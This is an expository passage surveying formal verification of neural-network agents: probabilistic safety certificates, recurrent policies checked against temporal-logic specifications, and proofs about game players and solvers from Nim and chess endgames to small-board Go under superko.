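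If the environment is random, it may be impossible to prove that an agent will always stay safe, so the proof has to bound the probability that it becomes unsafe. One way to do this uses a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. For example, a gambler who enters a fair game with one coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding 20 coins, since otherwise the average holding would exceed one coin. Similarly, if a supermartingale used as a safety certificate starts at 1 or less, never goes below zero and is at least β in every unsafe situation, the agent's chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most 1/β.

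Often the agent must also reach a target. *VeRecycle* (2025) defines a *reach-avoid specification* as one that sets a minimum probability of doing so without passing through an unsafe state. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) uses networks to learn certificates that guarantee this probability is at least 1 − 1/β for systems with continuous random noise, so a 95% guarantee needs β = 20.

Researchers don't have to trust the training, because a network that has learned a false certificate fails the check. A verifier can do this check with the same methods it uses for a single pass through a network. Li and colleagues combine the policy, the environment model and the certificate into one computation. The requirement that the certificate's value fall at every step then becomes an inequality about one function, which α,β-CROWN checks by branch and bound. If it finds a counterexample, researchers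 can add it to the training data and try again.

α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input, but the edge of an invariant is usually curved. Requiring the condition to hold throughout a surrounding box would reject many valid certificates. The tutorial therefore uses the verifier to show that every point in the box either lies outside the invariant or meets the condition.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) report times for such checks in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They verified all six of their learned certificates on an ordinary desktop computer with an old graphics card. Checking the largest network, which has hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took 635 seconds to check a certificate that the new method checked in 1.7 seconds, and it ran out of time on the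 largest network.

The slowest check took 36 minutes and required about three million regions, although the network had only two hidden layers of 64 units. This check appears to be the one for the cart-pole, a cart that carries a hinged pole. The state has only four variables: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. The safety condition limits the cart's position but adds no limit on the pole beyond the model's own range of 30 degrees either way.

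A *control* barrier function guarantees only that in every situation in the set, some allowed action keeps the system there. A particular trained policy might still choose an action that takes the system out of the set.

### Agents with memory

The drone's correction depends only on where it is now, but many agents cannot see the whole situation and have to remember earlier observations. They do this by carrying a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. Two agents in the same place can act differently because they arrived by different routes, so an invariant has to cover combinations of situation and hidden state.

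Hosseini and colleagues verify agents of this kind, controlled by recurrent networks, and illustrate the difficulty with a very small one. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and stores one number *z*, which starts at 0:

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

The second inner term is never smaller than the first, so *z* stays at 0 forever. Interval bounds don't capture this relation between the terms, so they let *z* rise by 1 at each step. After three steps the upper bound is 3, and a verifier that relies on it cannot prove that *z* is at most 2. A verifier that encodes all three steps exactly can prove this.

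They write their specifications in *linear temporal logic*, a language for statements about sequences of situations. Its basic statements here are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the cart is less than 1 unit from the centre". Operators add time:

- *Next* p: p holds one step from now.
- *Always* p: p holds now and at every later step.
- *Eventually* p: p holds now or at some later step.
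- p *until* q: q holds at some point, and p holds at every step before it.

The operators can be combined. "Eventually always at a landmark" means the agent reaches a landmark and stays there, while "always eventually at a landmark" allows it to leave as long as it keeps coming back.

When linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or" describe both the agent and its environment, verifying a statement about a fixed number of steps is *decidable*, meaning that some procedure always ends with the right answer. The number of variables in the unrolled problem grows only in proportion to the number of steps, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially.

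Hosseini and colleagues prove that no procedure can settle every statement about what happens over unlimited time. Recurrent networks can imitate any computer program, so a procedure that could always determine whether an output will *ever* exceed some value could also determine whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no procedure can do. The proof assumes that the network's hidden values have unlimited precision. A real computer has finitely many memory states, so the question can be answered in principle, but there are far too many states to check.

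Three partial methods still settle many unlimited cases:

- **Bounded search** proves "eventually" if the event always happens within the steps searched, and disproves "always" if it finds a violation.
- **Lasso search** looks for a path that returns to an earlier combination of situation and memory without reaching the goal. The agent could repeat that loop forever, so "eventually" is false.
- **Invariants** prove "always". The search works outward from the starting situations and inward from all situations, as in the drone example.

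Each method can also end without an answer.

The experiments used four standard reinforcement learning environments and a limit of 10,000 seconds per question. In Cart Pole, the policy had to keep the cart near the centre and the pole within a given tilt forever. The verifier proved this for a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units at all four tilt limits, from 4.5 to 18 degrees, taking about 5 to 12 seconds per proof. For a policy with one layer of 16 units, it found violations in under three seconds. A policy with one layer of 32 units was much harder to check, and two of its four questions ran out of time. The formula as printed limits the tilt in only one direction, which is probably a slip, but a proof of that formula would not cover tilt in the other direction.

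In Pendulum, the policy had to eventually swing a pendulum upright, and the search covered up to 20 steps. Each question took at most about three minutes for a network with a single layer of 10 units, and between 36 minutes and nearly two hours for a single layer of 20. With two layers of 10 units, three of the four questions timed out.

Lunar Lander adds uncertain wind. Here the policy had two recurrent layers of 32 units, and the question was whether the craft's tilt would be below a limit after a fixed number of steps. With a limit of 6 degrees, the times in seconds were:

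| Steps | Method of 2019 | Method of 2023 | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 6 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 414 | 26 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,649 | 78 | 50 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392 | 396 |

With this limit, bound propagation alone was enough to answer the questions about one, two and three steps almost instantly, but it failed on the longer ones, which needed the exact method. The claimed speed-up over the 2023 method is around an order of magnitude, but the paper's figures show a factor of about four at ten steps, which is only a small part of a landing.

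### Several agents at once

The fourth environment, Simple Spread, has two or four agents that should cover a set of landmarks without colliding. Each agent's policy had two recurrent layers of 8 units. Hosseini and colleagues checked whether the first agent reaches a landmark and stays there, and whether it keeps returning to one, with time limits of up to nine steps on each temporal operator. The running time grew almost exponentially with the limit. The paper reports that the formula for staying is true and the formula for returning is false. These results are doubtful, because an agent that stays at a landmark satisfies both formulas. The paper has probably swapped a label.

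All the agents in these tests have fixed policies. Kwiatkowska describes work on a harder case, in which an opponent may do anything the model allows. In one example, a car must avoid a pedestrian. A trained network predicts from the pedestrian's last two positions whether they intend to cross, and the car accelerates or brakes. The analysis is a worst case because the pedestrian in the model knows everything about the situation and tries to cause a crash.

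The network in this work is used only for perception. An algorithm computes the car's strategy by dividing the continuous space into regions where the network gives the same output and solving small optimisation problems over these regions. This gives a bound on how well the strategy does against every opponent in the model, as a proof about exploitability requires. But the method constructs a new strategy rather than verifying one that a network has already learned. Its examples are also small, such as two vehicles parking on an 8-by-8 grid, and Kwiatkowska names scalability as a major remaining challenge.

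### When the agent also searches

All the policies above compute an action with one pass through a network. A Go program like AlphaGo combines its network with tree search, so a proof has to cover the whole search.

On each visit, the program walks down the tree of moves it has already examined. At every fork, it chooses a move using a formula that combines the average value found below that move, the probability the network initially gave it and the number of earlier visits. When the program reaches a new position, it runs the network there and updates the averages along the path. After the last visit, it usually plays the move with the most visits. If it makes 100 moves in a game, with 1,000 visits for each, it may run the network up to 100,000 times. The unrolled single-agent problems that Hosseini and colleagues attempted had at most 20 network passes.

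Besides the number of passes, a further difficulty is that the program uses the network's earlier outputs to choose which position to examine next. Suppose a verifier covers a group of positions at once and can only show that one move's value lies between 0.48 and 0.52, and another's between 0.49 and 0.53. Either move may have the higher value, so the verifier has to follow two searches, which run the network on different positions. If this happens on 20 visits, there may be about a million searches to follow.

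If a program is deterministic, anyone can run its search on a single position and see what it plays. Many programs are not deterministic, because they add random noise or run several searches in parallel. If the program searches for five seconds instead of a fixed number of visits, its move also depends on the speed of the computer. A program that keeps its search tree from one move to the next also has a memory, and the proof has to include that memory.

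A theorem about the network alone is not enough to prove what the agent does, because search may correct a bad first choice, or reject a good one because the network gave a wrong value to a position deep in the tree. But if the search follows every line of play to the end of the game, the network affects only how quickly the search finishes, and a proof needs only the rules and the search algorithm.

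### What the proofs assume about the world

The proof assumes that no gust pushes the drone more than 1 metre. If gusts can push it 1.6 metres, four in a row from the same side can take it from 1 metre to 3.06 metres, beyond the limit. The theorem is still valid, but it doesn't apply to gusts that strong.

The published proofs also rely on approximate models of the environment. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric formulas in their environments with piecewise-linear approximations, so their theorems apply only to the approximations unless the proofs also account for the error. A benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe replaces the physics of a small flying robot with a ReLU network trained to imitate it. Kwiatkowska describes controllers whose environment model is a network fitted to recorded interactions. A proof can hold for either of these learned models and fail for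 the real machine.

In the position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) argues that this problem affects the whole field. Methods that build proof into training either need an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, need exact and differentiable equations for the environment, or do not scale to large problems. Delgrange considers it brittle to train a policy first and verify it afterward, since goals and surroundings change. Delgrange instead proposes an agent that keeps learning a model of the world and measuring how far to trust it, but this is a research agenda and not a working system.

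A narrower remedy is to repair the proof when something changes. When an obstacle appears after deployment, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adjusts the barrier certificate only around that obstacle, and changes the policy too if necessary. The repair succeeded in every test on four benchmarks with five new obstacles and took tens of seconds on average, while retraining from scratch mostly failed. Until the repair is finished, there is no proof that the agent will avoid the new obstacle.

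Most of the systems are also small. The slowest check by Vertovec and colleagues used as many regions as a uniform grid over four variables with about 42 cells along each axis. With six variables, the same spacing would give about 5.5 billion cells. Verifiers save work by splitting regions only where they need to, but the work still grows rapidly with each added variable. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's, but could prove invariance only for systems with up to six variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) also describes this rapid growth in computation as an open problem.

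A verifier can handle much larger systems if they are *monotone*, meaning that raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. In a monotone traffic network, for example, more cars on the road now never mean fewer later. Alavi and colleagues use this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables and a traffic network with 1,000. If higher values are also always worse for safety, the verifier needs to check only the extreme cases. The method doesn't need the system's equations, but it does need a simulator that gives the correct next state from any starting point, and someone has to know in advance that the system is monotone. The drone's loop is monotone, but it wouldn't be if the network overcorrected, because a drone that started further to the right would then end up further to the left.

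## Small games in which a player has been proved correct

The proofs about carts and landing craft rely on approximate models of physics, but the rules of a game are exact. In a small game, a computer can also check every position one at a time. In games with too many positions for that, proofs about players have succeeded only when a short set of rules describes the player or the winning strategy.

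### Three ways to solve a game

A *solved game* is one whose result under perfect play somebody has proved. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, uses a standard classification with three degrees:

- **Ultra-weakly solved:** we know the result from the starting position, but not necessarily how to achieve it.
- **Weakly solved:** we know a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position.
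- **Strongly solved:** we know an optimal strategy from every legal position.

In the board game Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with stones. Draws are impossible and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player must be able to force a win on a board of any size. The argument solves Hex only ultra-weakly, because it doesn't identify any winning moves.

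Checkers, with about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, is much larger than any game in which researchers have proved a learned player correct. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backward from the end of the game to find the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forward from the start until the lines of play they needed reached those positions. Their result is a weak solution, meaning that it gives each side a way to secure at least a draw from the starting position but leaves most other positions unsolved.

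To check a player against a strong solution, let v(s) be the value of a position *s* to the player whose turn it is: +1 for a forced win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a forced loss. A move is optimal if it preserves this value:

−v(position after the move) = v(position before the move)

The minus sign is needed because the opponent moves next. If the opponent opens in a corner at tic-tac-toe, the position is worth 0 to the second player. A reply in the centre keeps the value at 0, but a reply on an edge gives the opponent a forced win, so the left side becomes −1 and the condition fails.

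A program can calculate each position's value, the result with perfect play on both sides, by working backward from finished games. It then runs the player once in each position and checks that the chosen move preserves that value. If every move does, the player never gets a worse result than the starting position's value, however the opponent plays. This follows one move at a time, as in the proof that an agent never leaves an invariant.

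Never giving up a theoretical win is enough to win a game that must end. In chess, however, a player with an extra rook can move it back and forth indefinitely, keeping the theoretical win but never winning. Proving that a chess player wins therefore requires also showing that it makes progress, for instance that each move reduces the number of moves needed to force mate.

### Ten networks with hand-written weights

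Garrido Merchán had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, write every weight of ten game-playing networks from the rules. None of the networks learned from games or any other data.

The construction relies on ReLU units that test whether several conditions hold at once. If *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b + c − 2) is 1 only when all three are 1. Such units detect whether a move completes a line, blocks one, and so on. Each condition adds to the move's score, and the weights are far enough apart that completing a line outranks everything less important. Where these rules chose a wrong move, the language model could add a unit that recognises that single position and overrides them.

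A program then checked six of the networks in every reachable position:

| Game | Positions | Stored exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Nim, three piles of up to 7 | 512 | 0 |
| Wythoff's game, two piles of up to 7 | 64 | 57 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 4,520 | 80 |
| Dots and Boxes, four boxes | 4,095 | 556 |
| Connect Four, 4 by 5 board, three in a row | 104,399 | 751 |
| Othello, 4 by 4 board | 53,651 | 2,537 |

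The tic-tac-toe network never loses, whichever side it plays. The other five get the best available result from every position, whatever the opponent does.

The number of exceptions depends more on the game's tactics than on its size. Wythoff's game is Nim with an extra move that takes the same number of objects from both piles. Its winning rule involves the golden ratio, an irrational number, and no fixed-size circuit of this kind can compute the rule for piles of every size, so the network stores an answer for each of the 57 winning positions. In the small Connect Four game, the general rules are right in more than 99% of positions, and the stored exceptions correct the other 751.

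The language model also wrote networks for standard Connect Four and Othello. These games have too many positions to list, so the networks have no stored exceptions. They won at least 86% of their games against random play but lost all 1,600 games against programs that looked only three or four moves ahead.

The last two networks play chess endgames, one with a king and rook against a king and the other with a king and queen against a king. The rook network found an immediate checkmate in 84.9% of the positions that had one, and the queen network in 100%. But when each played 3,000 simulated games against an opponent that always chose the most damaging reply, the rook network forced mate in only 0.57% of games and the queen network in only 9.13%. A forced mate can take 16 moves with a rook, and the rook network's move brought mate closer in only 7% of positions.

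Both network architectures are capable of perfect play here. In a separate attempt, Claude Opus 5 built versions that store the distance to mate for every position, and these always force mate. Garrido Merchán concludes that the language models could not find a compact calculation that does the same job.

Ordinary programs carried out these checks, without a proof assistant (software that mechanically checks each step of a proof), so the results depend on the checking program having the right rules. In another attempt, a second copy of Sonnet 5 overlooked the rule that a king may capture an undefended rook, both in its network and in its checker. The exhaustive check of legal moves passed, and the error appeared only when the model played out whole games.

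These networks show that a person can write a player that passes an exhaustive check, but not that a trained player is correct. The same check would work just as well on a trained network. The check took about 100 seconds for the small Connect Four game. At that rate, checking the roughly 10¹³ positions of the standard board would take about 300 years. Faster hardware could shorten that a great deal, but a game like chess would still have too many positions to enumerate.

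### A trained chess network against perfect tables

*Endgame tablebases* give the exact result of every chess position with up to seven pieces, including the kings. Haque, Wei and Müller used them in *On the Road to Perfection* (2022) to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program whose network learned from games against itself. The tests covered every non-trivial endgame with three or four pieces, except positions where every move leads to the same result. A mistake was any move that turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

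| Endgame | Positions tested | Mistakes by early network | Mistakes by strong network | Strong network with 400 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and queen v king | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 |
| King and rook v king | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| King and pawn v king | 8,596 | 390 | 5 | 0 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 252 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 3,075 | 36 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 20,884 | 423 |

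Across all nine endgames, the strong network made 47,586 mistakes in 20.7 million positions without search. With 400 visits of search it made 714, or about one in every 29,000 positions. Few testers watching ordinary games would notice mistakes that rare.

The zeros in the first two rows come close to a theorem about a trained network, but three gaps remain. First, Haque and colleagues tested only one of each set of mirror-image positions and left for later work the question of whether Leela treats the others the same way. Second, Leela's network also takes the preceding positions as input, so it may play differently when the same position arises in a game. Third, avoiding mistakes does not guarantee a win. Garrido Merchán's queen network never lost its queen or gave an avoidable stalemate in any position, so it would also make no mistakes by this definition, yet it rarely forced mate.

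Search usually corrects the network. *Impartial Games* (Bei Zhou and Søren Riis, 2022) gives an example in which Leela's network at first ranks the wrong move highest in a position with a forced mate in two, but the search finds the mate in under a millisecond. Search can also replace a good move with a worse one. In one position that Haque and colleagues examined, the network alone ranked a winning pawn move highest, but searches of up to 1,600 visits chose a king move that only draws. From about 2,700 visits, the program consistently chose the winning move.

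### A Pong player that never misses

When a game has infinitely many positions, no program can check them one by one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this by replacing a trained network with a simpler player. Their game was a toy version of Pong with a wall in place of the opposing paddle. The player has to keep the ball in play with a paddle at the bottom of the screen.

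The researchers first trained a neural network, which played perfectly in 50 test runs of 250 steps. Their method, VIPER, then trained a decision tree to copy it. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of simple checks, such as whether the ball is to the left of some point. VIPER lets a tree play, records which action the network would have chosen in each situation, and uses these records to train the next tree. It gives the most weight to situations in which a wrong action would do the most harm. The final tree had 31 nodes and also played perfectly in tests.

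To prove that the tree never loses, Bastani and colleagues needed to show only that whenever the ball is in the upper half of the screen and falling, the paddle sends it back up within 40 steps. The ball then returns to the upper half, and the same argument applies. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and the tree's tests are linear, so the claim is a large combination of linear inequalities. They gave it to Z3, a general-purpose solver for such problems.

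Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. The researchers could fix this either by adding a node to the tree that chose a safer action in that region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either fix, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the player never loses.

The first fix corrects the player, and the second makes the game easier. Both proofs also assume a minimum vertical speed for the ball, and neither applies to the original network. The network did not make the mistake that Z3 found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that it may make others. They could not attempt the same proof for the Atari version of Pong because they had no model of how that game's state changes from one step to the next.

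### A Connect Four program that wins from six openings

In standard Connect Four, players drop discs into a board with seven columns and six rows, and try to line up four. Victor Allis and James Allen independently showed in 1988 that the first player can always win by playing perfectly.

In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) built a first player with help from GPT-4 and Claude. The language models wrote ordinary code, divided into many small rules that request or block moves. Each rule has a priority, and completing a line of four ranks above blocking the opponent. No part of the player learned from games.

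Berzack and Katz used a model checker, a program that explores every situation a system can reach, to look for games that the agent loses. In one, the agent missed an obvious win. In another, the opponent had three discs on a diagonal with an open space at each end, and the agent could block only one end. The language model did not spot this problem on its own, but it wrote a rule to prevent it once the researchers explained it.

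The finished agent won all its games against three online programs. Two of those programs always play the same way, so each provided only one distinct game. The agent played ten games against the third.

The complete game was too large for the model checker, so Berzack and Katz fixed the first moves of both players in six different ways and proved that the agent always wins from each resulting position. In at least one of these positions, the agent already has two threats and the opponent cannot block both, so the agent has nearly won before the proof begins. Another position is less obviously won, so the proof for it is more informative. Berzack and Katz say that the agent may still lose from other positions. Their proofs therefore don't show that it wins from the start of the game, although a winning strategy exists from there.

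### Proofs about search and endgame strategies

Other machine-checked proofs concern the algorithms and tables that game programs use. *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms* (Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering, 2025) verifies several versions of *minimax*, the basic tree search in which each side chooses its own best move. The paper uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

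The difficult case involves a table of earlier results, which saves a program from searching a position again when a different order of moves leads to it. A stored result may come from a deeper search than the current one, so the final value need not match a search to any single depth. Wesselink and colleagues therefore require the value to be an acceptable result for some game tree that covers at least the requested depth and may go deeper in places. They proved that a version described on Wikipedia meets this requirement, using about 850 lines of Dafny that take four seconds to check. They also found a counterexample showing that a variant published by Tony Marsland can break the requirement, though this doesn't necessarily mean that the variant chooses bad moves in practice.

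The theorem holds for any values the program assigns to the positions where the search stops, so a correct search can still choose a losing move if a neural network estimates those values badly.

In 2005 Joe Hurd used the HOL4 proof assistant to construct tables for all four-piece chess endgames without pawns, and to prove that the tables follow from the laws of chess. In 2015 Filip Marić and colleagues used another proof assistant, Isabelle, to prove that a written strategy for king and rook against king always leads to mate. That strategy is a short list of rules devised by people, so a compact way to win this endgame exists, although the hand-written rook network, with over two million parameters, does not implement one. Marić's theorem would apply to a learned player only if somebody proved that the player always follows the strategy.

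### Why self-play struggles with Nim

Nim has a very short winning rule. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To see who is winning, write each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. With piles of 3, 5 and 6:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every column contains an even number of ones, so the player to move loses against correct play. Any move changes a single pile and therefore makes at least one column odd. The opponent can always make every column even again by choosing a pile with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping that pile's digits in all the odd columns. This makes the pile smaller, so it is a legal move. The opponent can repeat this until no counters remain. Charles Bouton proved the rule in 1901 for any number of piles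 of any size.

A network can represent the rule exactly. If *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, this formula gives 1 when their sum is odd and 0 when it is even:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1)

The hand-written Nim network combines such units and needs no stored exceptions.

Learning the rule by self-play is harder. *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) reports that, in the experiments in *Impartial Games*, learning in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and chess, got worse as Nim boards grew. One likely reason is that counting only part of a column doesn't help. A chess network can make a useful prediction from an extra queen alone, but counting the ones in every pile except the last doesn't show whether the total is odd or even. Early in self-play, both sides also make many errors, so the result of a game is a poor guide to who was winning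 earlier.

Riis proves a related limit for networks that have a fixed number of layers and whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed range that doesn't grow with the board. No family of such networks can play perfectly from a single view of the board at every board size. A limited number of inputs can always switch on a unit in such a network. This makes the whole network equivalent to a shallow logic circuit of a type that cannot tell whether an arbitrarily large input contains an odd or even number of 1s.

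The proof assistant Lean has checked the core of this argument, assuming the older theorems about circuits. The result does not apply to ordinary networks, which use signed weights and floating-point numbers. It also does not rule out perfect play on a board of fixed size or address how easily training finds a solution. It cannot by itself explain why self-play failed in the earlier experiments.

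Riis also shows that giving the network the previous position can help. If every column was even in that position, the network only has to identify what the opponent changed. In an experiment with 20 piles and a million labelled examples, a network given both positions learned to restore even columns, while one given only the current position did poorly. The method does not work from an arbitrary starting position, because the previous columns may not have been even.

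With 20 piles of up to 15 counters, Nim has 2⁸⁰ positions, or about 10²⁴. Bouton's theorem covers all of them, but no computer could run a trained network on each one. A proof that the network plays perfectly would have to show that its learned weights compute Bouton's rule or an equivalent.

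## What has been proved about Go, and what has not

Nobody has found a rule for Go as short as Bouton's rule for Nim, so proofs about Go boards depend on computer search. Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, which is 19 by 19 in the full game. Touching stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and removes it from the board. Either player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then counts their own stones and the empty points that only those stones surround. White also receives a fixed number of points, the *komi*, to compensate for moving second.

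A proof about Go might establish any of three things:

- **The value of a board:** Black's winning margin, before komi, if both sides play perfectly.
- **A strategy that achieves it:** a tree with one move for the winner in each position and every possible reply by the loser.
- **The correctness of a player:** a particular program, such as AlphaGo, always chooses a move that keeps the best available result.

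Solvers, the programs that search for such proofs, have established values and strategies for small boards. To show that the 4×6 board is worth 8 points, a solver must prove that Black wins if komi is 7.5 and that White wins if komi is 8.5. On 5×5, Black can win all 25 points, so the solver only needs to prove that Black wins if komi is 24.5.

### Proof-number search

To prove that Black wins, a solver needs to find only one winning move at each position where it is Black's turn, called an OR node. At each position where it is White's turn, called an AND node, it must show that Black wins whatever White plays.

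*Proof-number search*, which Victor Allis and two colleagues published in 1994, uses this difference to decide where to look next. Each position has a proof number, the smallest number of open positions that the program would still have to prove are wins for Black. An unexamined position counts as 1, a proved win as 0 and a proved loss as infinity. The program takes the smallest number among Black's moves at an OR node and adds the numbers of all White's replies at an AND node.

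Suppose Black can play A, which leaves White three replies, or B, which leaves two:

| What the program knows | Move A | Move B | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Black wins after the first reply to B | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
| Every answer to the second reply leaves White four more replies | 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 3 |
| Black wins after all three replies to A | 0 | 4 | 0 |

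The program starts with B because B has fewer open replies. When B turns out harder than it looked, the program switches to A and completes the proof without settling B. A second count, the disproof number, plays the same role in proving that Black cannot win. It adds the numbers for Black's moves and takes the smallest number among White's replies.

Proof numbers can underestimate how much work a proof will take, because they are calculated as if the move with the least work left will win. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this by using random games to estimate the chances of winning. If the first two moves have an 80% and a 75% chance of failing, there is a 60% chance that the program will need to search the third, so it counts 60% of the third move's expected work.

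The original algorithm keeps its whole tree in memory. *Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) describes the usual remedy, a depth-first version that uses a table of earlier results, as some minimax programs do.

### Groups that can never be captured

A search would take far longer if it had to play every game to the last capture, so solvers need a way to recognise stones that are already safe. The simplest safe chain surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. If the chain is Black's, the rules forbid White from playing in either eye while the other is open, because the new stone would have no liberties and would capture nothing.

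In 1976 David Benson published a test that extends this argument to larger areas. For Black's stones, it works as follows:

1. List all Black chains, and all the connected regions of points that hold no Black stone.
2. Count a region as vital to a chain if the chain touches every empty point in it.
3. Discard every chain with fewer than two vital regions, then every region that borders a discarded chain.
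4. Repeat until nothing changes.

White can never capture the chains that are left, no matter how many moves White makes in a row (Tsai, Wei and colleagues, 2024, *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database*). The test is sound but not complete, because some groups are safe without passing it. In a *seki*, for example, opposing groups share liberties, and whoever tries to capture first loses their own stones.

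### Why the ban on repetition makes stored results unsafe

In a *ko*, two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, with each capture restoring the board to its position before the opponent's last move. The basic ko rule forbids only the immediate recapture. *Positional superko*, which is in the Chinese rules as written and is common in computer Go, forbids any move that recreates an earlier whole-board position.

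Under superko, the board alone does not determine who wins. Suppose Black can win a position only by making a capture that produces board Z. Black wins if Z has not occurred earlier in the game, but loses if it has, because the capture is then illegal. A solver that stores "Black wins" for the position in the first case and reuses that result in the second will wrongly conclude that Black wins.

One safe option is to reuse a result only when the entire set of earlier boards is the same, but that rarely happens. MIGOS, an early solver, solved 4×4 Go in seconds under basic ko but took 1.1 hours under a form of superko. Randall and colleagues instead replay the stored proof in the new game and check that its moves are still legal, which takes longer for larger proofs.

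Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, found a much cheaper check. They prove that a stored win remains valid in a game with a different history if three conditions hold:

- None of the boards that the winner creates in the proof has already occurred in the new game.
- Every earlier board that made one of the loser's moves illegal in the original proof has also occurred in the new game, so the loser has no new options.
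- The winner has not lost a stone, earlier in the new game, on any point that the proof counts as secure territory.

Boards that the loser creates do not matter, because if one of them has already occurred, the loser has one option fewer, which cannot hurt the winner. The solver stores a short summary of each proof and compares it with the boards played so far. This check may reject a proof that is still valid, but it will not accept one that breaks a condition. On the 3×7 board, this theorem reduced the search from 664 billion steps to 112 million.

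Benson's test also needs changes. The chains it identifies are still safe, but their owner may have to capture intruding stones to claim the area inside them, and superko can forbid the capture. Kharma and Schintke therefore require a chain to touch every point of a region, including those under enemy stones, and they apply the condition about earlier captures here too. Passing can also invalidate the result. In one 3×3 position, Benson's test gives Black all nine points, but Black has just passed. If White passes too, the game ends with three points each and White wins on komi.

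### Which boards are solved

In 2003, van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk used MIGOS to solve 5×5 Go (*Solving Go on small boards*). In 2009, van der Werf and Winands extended the results to most boards of up to 30 points and found several errors in solutions published by human experts (*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards*). Both studies used basic ko with special conventions for longer cycles.

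Randall and colleagues gave the first proof for the 5×5 board under positional superko. Their program took 5.25 hours with six processes, while Kharma and Schintke's solver, Sanko, needs 16 minutes with six threads. Part of this twentyfold speedup comes from hardware, because Sanko ran on server processors and the earlier program on a four-core laptop. Sanko also established the superko values of 23 other boards, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. The times below are for a machine running 192 threads.

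| Board | Points | Value under basic ko | Value under superko | Sanko's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×6 | 24 | 8 | 8 | 1.5 minutes |
| 5×5 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.3 minutes |
| 4×7 | 28 | 28 | 12 | 55 minutes |
| 3×10 | 30 | at least 6 | 8 | 3.9 hours |
| 5×6 | 30 | 4 | 4 | 18.7 hours |
| 1×18 | 18 | unsolved | 1 | 28.7 hours |

The single-row board took the longest to solve, although it has the fewest points. Play on single-row boards consists largely of captures and recaptures, so nearly every proof depends on the moves that led to the position, and the solver can reuse very little of its earlier work. For one proof on the 1×12 board, Sanko made 1.5 billion search steps but visited only 163,000 distinct positions.

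The 4×7 board shows that a small change in the rules can matter a lot. In van der Werf and Winands's line of best play, Black captures everything and wins by 28. Kharma and Schintke replayed this line under superko and found that White has a better reply after Black's 25th move, leading to a ko in which White captures a stone. Black cannot recapture, because that would repeat an earlier board position, and any other move that changes the board leaves Black's own group with a single liberty. Black and then White pass, and White's group survives. Under the 2009 rules, Black's pass lifts the ban on recapturing, so Black can retake the ko and kill the group.

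After White's better reply, Black wins by only 3 points, so Black does best to leave the published line earlier and win by 12. This value and the published one are each correct under their own rules. The two environment models differ only in how they treat repetition and the end of the game, but that difference changes the value by 16 points.

These results also depend on the solver being free of bugs. Kharma and Schintke compared Sanko with slower reference calculations about 78,000 times without a mismatch, and published the source code and the command for every run. But rerunning the program would repeat any bug in it, and Sanko does not produce a certificate that a small, separate program could check. Kharma and Schintke describe writing such certificates under superko as an open problem, because a certificate would have to include proofs that depend on the game's history.

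### Killall-Go on a 7×7 board

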